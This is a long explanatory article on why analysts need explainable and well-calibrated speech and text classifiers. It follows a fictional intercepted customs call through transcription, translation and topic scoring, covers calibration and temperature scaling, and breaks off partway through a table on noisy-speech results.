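# Why analysts need explainable speech and text classifiers, and the methods that explain them

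## How analysts work with speech and text classifiers

Intelligence services, police forces, customs authorities and hospitals hold far more recordings and documents than their staff can listen to or read. Some now first run the material through machine-learning software that transcribes, translates and labels it, and ranks it by likely importance. The analyst is the person who reads those outputs and is answerable for the conclusion drawn from them, and may be an intelligence officer, detective, prosecutor or psychiatric nurse.

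Triage means ordering a large collection so that people examine the most promising items first. Barry Chen and co-authors describe the need for it in The Next Wave's *Machine Learning* (2019), an issue of the US National Security Agency (NSA) research magazine. In their example, an analyst receives a hard drive and has until the end of the day to find everything on it about one subject. Keywords on every file would make this easy, but they are often missing and hard to create. An earlier item in an internal NSA newsletter, SIDToday's *Technology to Help Transcribers* (2003), reports tests of software meant to score voice files against criteria that analysts had written, so that transcribers could start with the best ones.

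Speech is still slow to analyse. The message-analysis system in *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) processes audio but no other multimedia, because the prosecutors who worked with its developers found audio the most time-consuming. *Autocrime* (Madikeri, Motlicek and colleagues, 2025) describes an open platform for analysing lawfully intercepted calls. The police forces in that project said that extracting preliminary information from raw data such as wiretap recordings makes up 50 to 80% of the work on a case.

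### A phone call in a customs investigator's queue

Suppose a customs investigator has 432 lawfully intercepted phone calls and suspects that someone is bringing untaxed cigarettes through a port. The case is fictional, but its size and complications come from *ROXSD* (Motlicek, Dikici and colleagues, 2024), in which volunteers acted out 432 wiretapped calls from a scenario first drafted by the Czech drug police. Some volunteers shared handsets or passed the phone to someone else during a call. Others switched to another language for a few sentences, mostly to talk business, and then switched back. Madikeri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of this size, it would take more than seven hours to separate informative calls from uninformative ones by hand, and more than 33 hours to transcribe them.

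In one of the investigator's calls, which lasts a little over three minutes, two men speak Russian. The caller says that a container will arrive on the twelfth with papers for tiles, and that a man in the yard will put on a new customs seal once the boxes are out. He then switches to English for two sentences to say that the payment is half now and half afterwards, in cash. Near the end, the man who answered hands the phone to somebody else. The investigator doesn't speak Russian, and the call reaches her only after six stages of processing.

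| Stage | What goes in | What comes out for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The sound | Russian, with 12 seconds of English |
| Voice comparison | The sound, and earlier recordings | Caller: probably a known freight agent. Other voice: unknown |
| Speech recognition | The sound and the language labels | Russian and English text with times |
| Translation | The Russian text | English text |
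| Topic classification | The full English text | "Smuggling arrangements" 0.81, "ordinary freight" 0.12, "personal" 0.04, "other" 0.03 |
| Ranking | Topic scores and voice matches for all 432 calls | Place 9 |

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several labels. The topic classifier here assigns the call to "smuggling arrangements". The score is the number the classifier gives each label, such as the 0.81 for this one. This score does not guarantee that 81 of every 100 such calls concern smuggling, even though it looks like a probability.

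**Language identification** comes first because speech recognition software usually requires the language as an input. Autocrime, for instance, has a separate vocabulary and separate models for each of its seven languages. If the software had labelled the whole customs call "Russian", a Russian recogniser would have turned the two English sentences into nonsense, and the mention of cash would have been lost.

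Miller, Tzoukermann and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus Creation and Evaluation for Speech-to-Text and Speech Translation*, describe a problem of this kind at the US National Virtual Translation Center. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. Their best Russian engine had an error rate of about 20% on one recording, and of 27% and 30% on two recordings in which some people spoke English. They think the English raised the error rate, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, since a fourth recording, for which they mention no English, had an error rate of 33%.

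**Voice comparison** also works on the sound. In Autocrime, a neural network turns each speaker's voice into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a voice embedding, and the software groups similar embeddings as one person. In the customs call, the speaker changes near the end. If the software misses the change, it attributes the second man's words to the first, and later stages won't reveal the error because the words themselves may be correct. A wrong identity also affects other records. In a simulated criminal network in *Graph2Speak* (2020), mistaking one speaker for another adds three false links between people.

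Speaker attribution is still unreliable on difficult recordings. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four video-analysis pipelines on 27 published recordings from British police body cameras. The pipeline that performed best on five of the six measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The recordings total only 118 minutes and over-represent severe incidents and edited footage, so this error rate should not be applied to routine police work, let alone to telephone calls with two separate channels.

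**Automatic speech recognition (ASR)** turns speech into text. The Russian for "on the twelfth" is *dvenadtsatogo* and for "on the nineteenth" is *devyatnadtsatogo*, which are easy to confuse on a poor line. In the customs call, the speaker says "on the twelfth" and the software outputs "on the nineteenth". The resulting sentence is grammatical and makes sense, but the date is a week late.

How often this happens depends heavily on the language and the product. In tests by Miller and colleagues, word error rates ranged from 12 to 33% for Arabic, from 18 to 49% for French and from 33 to 93% for Persian. Those engines are five years old, so the range of error rates is more informative than the rates themselves. Some of the errors did not matter, because the French transcribers had written some words in colloquial spellings and the standard spellings were counted as errors. Autocrime lets investigators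 supply names and code words that they expect, which makes the recogniser more likely to output them, presumably even where nobody said them.

**Translation** receives only the Russian text. The word for the customs seal, *plomba*, is also the ordinary word for a dental filling, and both senses take the same verb. In the English version of the call, a man in the yard therefore "puts in a new filling". Tone of voice might sometimes resolve an ambiguity, but the recogniser has already discarded it. Miller and colleagues give this as a reason to try systems that translate foreign speech directly into English text, because these still have access to stress and emotion.

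**Topic classification** then runs on the English text, including its mistakes. They do little damage here because "container", "papers" and "cash" remain, and the score is 0.81. If the two English sentences had been lost at the first stage, the score would have been 0.38. The classifier receives only the text, so its score doesn't reflect how close the choice was between "nineteenth" and another word.

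Published accuracy figures for a late stage can leave out errors made by earlier stages. One component of Autocrime decides whether each person named in a call is taking part in it or only mentioned. Madikeri and colleagues measure its accuracy only on names that the earlier stages found. If speech recognition misses a name, later stages cannot recover it, and the miss does not lower the component's measured accuracy.

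**Ranking** sorts the 432 calls by topic score and moves voices already known to the case higher. Errors are no longer visible at this stage. The call is ranked 9th, so the investigator will read it this morning. With a score of 0.38, it might have ranked 160th, and if she has time for only fifty calls, nobody would learn that the software had lost a sentence about cash.

A chain of fairly accurate components can still be unreliable as a whole. If each of the five stages before ranking had a 90% chance of handling a given passage correctly, and their mistakes were independent, all five would be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real mistakes are not independent because they cluster in noisy recordings, so all five stages are right more often than this on clean recordings and less often on noisy ones.

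### What the investigator can do

The investigator sees the rank, the label, the score, a probable name for the caller and a few lines of English on her screen. She can accept the output and put it in the case file unchanged, check the source by asking a Russian linguist to listen to the recording, correct any errors, or discard the call as irrelevant.

Which of these she chooses depends a good deal on how plausible the errors look. A mention of a dental filling in a container yard is odd enough that she will probably ask someone to listen to the recording. "The nineteenth" looks like an ordinary date, so she has no reason to check it, and if she accepts it, the search team will arrive at the port a week late.

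An analyst can check a claim against a recording only if the recording still exists and she can find the right moment in it. In Mustafa and Husain's design, every reported event and every utterance has a start and end time, so a reviewer can go from a claim to the footage that should support it. They propose that a person do this review but did not test it, so it is unknown how many errors reviewers would catch. The need to keep recordings has also come up over court transcripts in England and Wales. The Law Gazette reported that the Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, asked for audio recordings to be kept so that people can check the transcripts for accuracy.

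Autocrime lets investigators merge two voices it wrongly kept apart and enter what they already know, such as that two phone numbers belong to different people. But if the investigator changes "filling" to "seal" in the English text, the topic score and rank don't change until someone reruns those stages. Most of the calls she discards are ones she never reaches, because she stops at the fiftieth.

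A system has a human in the loop when a person reviews its output before that output has an effect. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase differently, and *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applies it mainly to people who label data or intervene in training to improve a model. A linguist who does this work for the Russian recogniser may never review its output for the customs call.

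### The same pattern in justice and health services

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Using AI to analyse foreign-language audio* (2026) describes a similar chain, tested on the ministry's own recordings. Staff used models from several leading AI providers to transcribe and translate the audio, then compared the results with human translations for accuracy, consistency and usefulness. They had difficulty with slang, overlapping speech and poor sound, which would also be familiar to the customs investigator. The team concluded that tools which do well on standard benchmarks do not always do as well on operational recordings, and that interpreting meaning and nuance still takes human judgement. It published no accuracy figures and did not name the languages, so the trial is better evidence of how the ministry plans to divide the work between people and models than of how well the models perform.

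The same ministry is much further along with transcribing English speech. Its probation officers use a separate tool, Justice Transcribe, to write up their meetings. The tool summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

In mental health care, clinicians triage patients using text. A clinician reads the referral letter and any earlier notes, then accepts the patient, rejects the referral or routes it to a more suitable team, all before anyone has met the patient. England's specialist services received between 370,000 and 470,000 new referrals in each month of 2023, according to *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024). Taylor and colleagues trained a classifier on the records of one regional health trust to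 recommend one of five specialist teams, including those for eating disorders and early psychosis. They stress that it is meant to assist clinicians, not to automate the decision.

Two of their design choices shaped the recommendations before the classifier produced any score. The field that recorded whether a team had accepted a patient was often unreliable, so they inferred acceptance from whether the referral was still open after 14 days. They also left out "reject" as a label, because a model trained on past rejections might learn to reject by default. When a clinician sees a recommendation for the eating disorders team, it therefore means that past patients with similar notes ended up with that team, and the model cannot recommend that no team take the patient.

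### Terms for talking about explanations

An analyst can seek a local explanation of a single output, such as the 0.81 the model gave the customs call, or a global explanation of how the model behaves across all inputs. A global explanation might show, for instance, which words tend to make the model more likely to label any intercepted call "smuggling arrangements".

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow how they reach a result. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of logistic regression on word counts, where each word has a weight that shows its influence on the result. The investigator could look up the weights of "container" and "cash" and see how they contribute to the call's score. Large neural networks are too opaque to read this way, so they need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method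 produces after the model has made its decision. For example, the investigator might get a copy of the transcript with the influential words highlighted.

This kind of highlighting usually uses attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. In the customs call, "cash" might get +0.30, "container" +0.18 and "filling" −0.05.

Such numbers can look right to the reader but be wrong about the model, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose most of the classifier's training examples of smuggling came from one wiretap whose target always opened calls with "Can you hear me?", and the customs call scored 0.81 largely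 because it opens the same way. A faithful explanation would highlight that greeting. An explanation that highlighted "cash" and "container" would be highly plausible to a customs investigator but wrong about what produced the score.

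## Why analysts need to know the reasons behind an output

The customs investigator could work down her ranked list without learning why a call came 9th, but she has four reasons to want to know. She has to decide whether to rely on the output, may have to defend her conclusion to someone else, needs to find and correct errors, and needs to notice when new calls no longer resemble those the classifier learned from. An explanation of the score helps with some of these tasks more than others, and sometimes a test result or a link to the recording works better.

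### Deciding when to rely on an output

Analysts are reluctant to act on an unexplained alert. In CyberScoop's *The NSA is experimenting with machine learning concepts its workforce will trust*, the agency's David Hogue said analysts would not trust an automated alert "without understanding how it got there in the first place". His colleague Neal Ziring expected staff to ask which observations led the software to recommend one action over another. Both worked on cyber operations, where an alert often calls for a quick response.

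Analysts trust a system less and work more slowly when they can't see how it reached its answer, according to *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The guidance describes analysts comparing a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, so that they learn about the system as well as the world. Dstl accepts that AI can cut the time needed for a decision from weeks to minutes, but expects analysts to lose some of the time saved working out why the system gave the answer it did.

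How much time they lose depends on how many alerts are false, and most are false when the target is rare. Take a larger collection of 10,000 calls, of which 20 matter. The classifier flags 90% of the calls that matter (its recall) and 5% of the calls that don't (its false-alarm rate).

| | Calls that matter | Other calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
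| All calls | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged calls that matter. Here it is 18 out of 517, or about 3.5%, so the investigator reviews almost 28 false alarms for every useful call. The classifier's overall accuracy is 95%, but this is a poor measure of its usefulness, since a program that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate.

Even with this precision, the classifier is worth having. At ten minutes a call, checking all 10,000 calls would take 1,667 hours, while checking only the 517 flagged calls takes 86. False alarms account for 83 of those 86 hours. If the investigator could dismiss each false alarm in one minute instead of ten, they would save about 75 hours. To save that much time by improving the classifier alone, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%.

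An explanation could make those quick dismissals possible. If the highlighted words are "container" and "boxes", and the lines around them are about a family moving house, she can go on to the next call. But the one-minute figure is an assumption, and a good summary might save as much time as an explanation. If the highlights are unfaithful and lead her to dismiss one useful call in six, she loses 3 of the 18. Explanations of flagged calls also won't help her find the two that the classifier missed.

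The amount of trust an explanation produces is a poor measure of its quality. When 499 of 517 flagged calls are false alarms, an explanation that made the investigator trust every alert more would do harm. Researchers also have no settled account of trust to guide designers. In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, Stracuzzi and Speed reviewed work in computer science, statistics, human factors and psychology, and found that these fields rarely cite one another and share no framework for what influences trust.

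### Answering for a conclusion to other people

An analyst may have to defend a conclusion long after she reached it. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021) interviewed six experienced analysts in British defence intelligence and asked each to recount a memorable task from start to finish. Several said they record their judgements and caveats, along with a trail back to the source reports. One wanted to have an answer ready "if someone comes back a month later, or 3 years later". Another described making a colleague play devil's advocate, reasoning that if you can't justify what you wrote, you should probably review it.

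Hepenstal and colleagues infer from this that software for analysts should explain its results and show what context it considered. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test it. They asked the six analysts about their work and did not have them compare systems with and without explanations.

The investigator can often justify her conclusion without explaining the score. If a Russian linguist listens to the call and confirms that the caller plans to replace a customs seal, the recording supports the conclusion, and the score of 0.81 only led her to the recording. She needs the reasons for an output much more when she has no other support for it. For example, she may not be able to confirm by ear the software's probable identification of the caller as a known freight agent. She would also have to explain the ranking itself if somebody asked why she read fifty calls and left the other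 382 unread. A defence lawyer would have good reason to ask this if one of the unread calls might support his client.

Senior officials are also wary of unexplained outputs. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is a study of this by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. CETaS conducted it for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. After interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, the researchers ran an exercise with 16 senior officials about a threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible classifier.

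All the officials were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of outputs they could not interpret, and asked for corroboration from sources they could interpret. They had more confidence in AI that identified an event than in AI that gave its cause. Most would let an AI output start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action based on it alone. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have been more cautious than usual because they knew researchers were watching them.

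Only a minority of the officials asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the models. Participants in the wider study generally thought a finished report need only mention the use of AI, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing error rates and other limits. Hughes and colleagues propose that the analyst reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into one confidence rating. This spares the minister the detail, but the analyst must understand the output well enough for both of them.

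### Finding and correcting errors

A classifier can give the right label for a bad reason, such as the greeting "Can you hear me?" in the earlier example. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem if the test calls came from the same wiretap as the training calls. A faithful explanation could reveal it from a single call. The developers could then add innocent calls that open with the same words and retrain the classifier.

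An explanation of one stage may not expose an error made at another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the 0.81 would not reveal the misheard date, because the date has little effect on whether a call sounds like smuggling. To catch the mistake, the investigator needs a link to the right moment in the recording, or some sign that the recogniser scored another word almost as highly.

Hughes and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which a biased model influences what people collect and then becomes more confident as it receives more data with the same bias. Triage could easily produce such a loop. Investigators don't open the calls at the bottom of the list, so nobody corrects the labels on those calls. If the developers then retrain the classifier on the calls that investigators did open, it learns mainly from calls it had already ranked highly.

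The investigator must also know enough to recognise that something is wrong. One analyst interviewed by Hepenstal and colleagues found new developments by reading reports and noticing what was unusual, which takes knowledge built up over years of such reading. The researchers argue that a result given without reasons prevents analysts from using this expertise and adding to it. They suggest that systems that flag unusual patterns should also show what is normal, and that forecasting systems should list the missing information that would improve their forecasts.

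What would a useful explanation contain? A 2021 report from CREST, the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, treats explanation as the way people and machines establish common ground. They need to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The report distinguishes three levels of relevance, which apply to the customs call as follows:

- A **cluster** is a group of features that usually occur together, such as "container", "seal" and "cash".
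- A **belief** is a reason why they occur together. Smugglers take goods out of a container and fit a new seal to hide it.
- A **policy** justifies the belief and connects it to an action, such as inspecting the container when it arrives and comparing the seal's number with the shipping papers.

A list of highlighted words shows the investigator the cluster at most. She supplies the belief and the policy from her own knowledge of smuggling, so a newcomer would learn much less from the same highlights.

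CREST also gives five guidelines. Explanations should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit their audience, be interactive and, where necessary, give people something to act on. Highlighting does reasonably well at including relevant features but badly at interaction. An interactive tool would let the investigator remove the two English sentences and see the score fall from 0.81 to 0.38, so she would know to have someone check those sentences first.

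### Noticing that the data have changed

A classifier learns from past calls, but smugglers change how they communicate. They adopt new code words, switch their cover goods from tiles to furniture, or move from phone calls to voice messages. The classifier's scores look just as precise after these changes as before.

Such decline is common. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vela and others, in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases. That figure doesn't show how far or how fast the models declined, so the investigator can't use it to decide when to stop relying on hers.

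When the target is rare, it is hard to detect a classifier's failures by testing it on new calls. Suppose the smugglers' new vocabulary cuts recall from 90% to 50% in the collection of 10,000. The classifier now misses 10 useful calls instead of 2, and they are among almost 9,500 unflagged ones. If a colleague listens to 200 of the unflagged calls at random, he has only about a 19% chance of hearing any of the 10. The investigator will find 10 useful calls in her flagged pile instead of 18, but she could assume that the smugglers made fewer useful calls that month.

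A global explanation might give an earlier warning. If "tiles" strongly influences the classifier's scores and the word has almost disappeared from recent calls, somebody should look into it. Counting words would also show that "tiles" had disappeared, but not that the classifier had depended on it. Explanations of individual alerts are less useful here because the investigator sees them only for calls that the classifier flagged, and the classifier is likely to miss calls that use the new vocabulary.

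### Standards for human analysis, applied to machines

Intelligence agencies already have rules about how analysts should give reasons. In the United States, these grew partly out of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of those programmes was among the estimates that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive told analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

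The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community website, the director approved the standards again in June 2023, and ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports against them.

The directive sets nine standards for analytic tradecraft. It applies to reports written by people and doesn't mention classifiers, but each standard suggests a requirement the investigator could set for her software.

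| Standard for the analyst's report | A matching request to make of the customs software |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources and methods | Say which calls the developers trained it on and where it performs badly |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Show how often calls with similar scores turned out to matter |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Keep the caller's words apart from the label "smuggling arrangements" |
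| Analyse alternatives | Show the case for "ordinary freight" |
| Be relevant to the reader | Point out the seal and the arrival date |
| Argue clearly and logically | Show how the evidence leads to the label |
| Explain changes in judgement | Say why an updated version scores the same call differently |
| Make accurate judgements | Give labels that are correct and specific enough to check |
| Use visual information where it helps | Mark the influential passages on a timeline of the call |

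ODNI is particularly strict about how analysts express uncertainty. They must use fixed terms, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They must also keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and may not put the two in the same sentence. The investigator's 0.81 is a score for what the text seems to be about, not a likelihood or a confidence level in ODNI's sense, so it would be wrong to report it as "smuggling is very likely".

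The directive doesn't bind her anyway, since it excludes purely law enforcement information. British intelligence analysts have their own Common Analytical Standards, which include requirements that work be auditable, rigorous and objective. Hughes and colleagues point out that an opaque model makes these standards harder to meet, because its output may combine sources of very different reliability.

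In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) turned the nine American standards into a rating scale for AI systems. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) has one item for each standard, and an evaluator marks each item from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"). In their example, an analyst uses software that groups documents by topic, gives each topic a title and writes a summary.

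The software earns a "good" for separating information from judgement. It shows how many reports the summary came from, links to them, and comes with documents describing the data, the model and the assumptions behind both. It does poorly on alternatives because it offers only one set of topics, titles and summaries, even though the data were noisy and incomplete enough to warrant others. The customs software would have the same flaw if the investigator's screen showed "smuggling arrangements" without the scores for the other labels.

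Blasch and colleagues present their ratings as illustrations and don't expect a tool built for one purpose to do well on every item. The scale's accuracy standard is mostly about expressing judgements precisely, with clear probabilities, so a system could score well on it and still be wrong.

Other researchers have since checked MAST against established questionnaires about trust, according to *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Cohen, Kim and colleagues used MAST to design two versions of a tool for intelligence reporting, and they note that features based on MAST can make a system seem more trustworthy without guaranteeing better results. A high MAST score is therefore evidence that a system gives analysts the kinds of information their profession values, but the agency still has to test whether analysts make better decisions with it.

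### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its main requirements for interpretable output to systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in policing, rather than to all AI systems. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.

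Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. That explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is much less detailed than an account of how each word affected a score.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could use the same call classifier without meeting these duties. A customs authority investigating cigarette smuggling could not rely on that exclusion. It is less clear whether the authority's classifier would count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation, but the Act exempts some systems that only do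 preparatory work, if they don't profile anyone.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

US federal rules put more weight on testing than on explanation. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human oversight. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so US intelligence analysts follow Directive 203 and their agencies' own policies instead.

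### When tested accuracy is enough

There is a serious argument for worrying more about results than reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good evidence that both drugs helped patients, and withholding them until somebody found the mechanism would have been cruel.

Convincing explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed it would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it puts patients at risk for the sake of an explanation that could be wrong.

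The same reasoning applies to the customs calls. If an opaque classifier finds 18 of the 20 calls that matter and a readable one finds 15, insisting on the readable one means missing three more. Whether readable models are less accurate is a separate question, but where they are, someone bears the loss. Hughes and colleagues also argue that refusing to use AI that provides better insights would breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, and one of their participants feared an "intelligence failure" if analysts could not keep up with the data.

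Whether medical AI must be explainable is still debated. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify the decisions they make with it.

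The argument for relying on tested accuracy instead of explanations is strongest for routine tasks with checkable answers, such as language identification. An agency can test the software on thousands of its own recordings whose language it already knows, and repeat the test every few months. If the software is right 99% of the time on each language and type of phone line, the analyst has little need to know which sounds led it to label a recording as Russian.

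The argument weakens when the investigator's cases differ from the test set. A clinical trial is most useful to a doctor whose patients resemble those in the trial, and the same is true of a classifier's test results. If the developers tested the customs classifier on calls about drugs, its 90% recall on those calls is weak evidence of how well it will find calls about cigarettes, which have different prices, routes and code words. The Ministry of Justice had the same problem in the trial on its own recordings.

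Rare targets also make test results uncertain. Finding 18 of 20 useful calls gives a measured recall of 90%, but with so few calls, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97%. The agency may not have any more confirmed smuggling calls to add to the test. Some intelligence questions have no answer to test against. Dstl notes that analysts rarely know what would have happened if they had made a different decision, and that in military cases, often nobody knows what the right choice was.

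Even after a perfectly representative test, the investigator would still have to combine the classifier's output with information about the case that the classifier doesn't have. She already suspects the freight agent, and finds his call in 9th place out of 432. The software moves known voices up the list, so the call may rank highly partly because she had already entered him as a suspect. Unless she can see why the call ranks so highly, she may mistake its position for independent evidence and count her own suspicion twice.

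## Showing how confident the system is

A confidence score is software's estimate of the probability that one of its outputs is correct. A speech recogniser can attach one to every word, and a classifier to every label. If the wrongly transcribed date in the customs call ("the nineteenth" instead of "the twelfth") had carried a low score, the investigator might have asked someone to listen to the recording.

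### Where the scores come from

A neural network that chooses among several options usually starts by giving each one a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for option k, and pₖ is its probability. Suppose that, for the date, the recogniser assigns logits of 2.0 to "nineteenth", 1.8 to "twelfth" and 0 to "twentieth", and every other word is too unlikely to matter. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The recogniser outputs "nineteenth" with a confidence of 0.51.

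Older recognisers kept a list of competing words for each position in a sentence. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) took its confidence scores from such lists, which could include the possibility that nobody had spoken at that point. Newer recognisers are often "end-to-end", meaning a single neural network turns sound into text. They output tokens, which can be shorter than a word. OpenAI's Whisper chooses among 51,865 tokens at each step (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*).

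A long word such as *devyatnadtsatogo* probably takes several tokens, so developers need a rule for combining the token scores into one word score. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each word the lowest score among its tokens. It also trains a small second network to estimate confidence from the recogniser's internal states, and these estimates separate correct words from incorrect ones better than softmax scores do.

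A word the recogniser leaves out usually has no confidence score. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran 90 English recordings through nine current recognisers and counted 7,489 missing words, none of which had a score. If the recogniser had dropped "not" from the customs call, the investigator would have had no doubtful word to check.

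Scores can also get lost between stages. The translation software never receives the 0.51, so it may translate *devyatnadtsatogo* with a confidence close to 1. If the screen shows only the translation's score, the investigator will think the date is reliable.

Even when she can see the 0.51, she learns only that the date needs checking. Noise on the line, an unfamiliar accent or two similar words could have produced the low score. She also can't tell from the topic classifier's 0.81 whether "cash" or the greeting led to the label. A high word score is not evidence of whether the speaker was telling the truth.

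### Calibration

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the software is right. Of 100 words with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

To test this, researchers group outputs with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. Suppose a Russian linguist transcribes 2,000 words from the customs agency's own calls, and a colleague compares them with the recogniser's output. This example uses three bins, though ten or more are usual.

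| Confidence | Words | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 880 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 600 | 0.75 | 420 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.6 | 400 | 0.45 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The investigator would expect about 50 wrong words in the top bin, but there are 120, and these are the words she is least likely to check.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of words:

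ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of words in bin m, N is the total number of words, accₘ is the share of words in the bin that were right, and confₘ is their average confidence. For the table, this comes to 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06.

ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so the bottom bin, where the recogniser is underconfident, counts the same as the middle one, where it is overconfident. It also depends on how many bins the researchers choose. More seriously, a useless score can have a perfect ECE. The recogniser got 75% of these words right, so if it gave every word a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but the investigator could not tell which words to check. She needs scores that are calibrated and clearly lower for wrong words than for right ones.

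Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much more overconfident. They think the overconfidence comes partly from training. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

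pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Temperature scaling is still the most widely used correction of its kind, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026). A temperature of 2 changes the topic scores for the customs call as follows:

| Label | Logit | Score before | Logit ÷ 2 | Score after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling arrangements | 3.3 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.55 |
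| Ordinary freight | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Personal | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Developers choose the temperature, T, that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 brings the scores closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Adjusting T doesn't change the order of the labels, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

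How well the correction works depends on the examples used to choose T, and Guo and colleagues assume that new data will resemble those examples. Intercepted calls often won't. To test how Whisper responds to changes in noise, Huo and colleagues added speech-like noise to recorded sentences and measured the ratio of speech to noise in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and noise are equally strong, and below that the noise is stronger.

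They then trained a correction on very noisy speech, from −18 to −5 dB. It was more elaborate than ordinary temperature scaling because it used one network to pick out tokens that looked overconfident and another to choose a temperature for each.

| Speech-to-noise ratio | ECE before | ECE after | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.7, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
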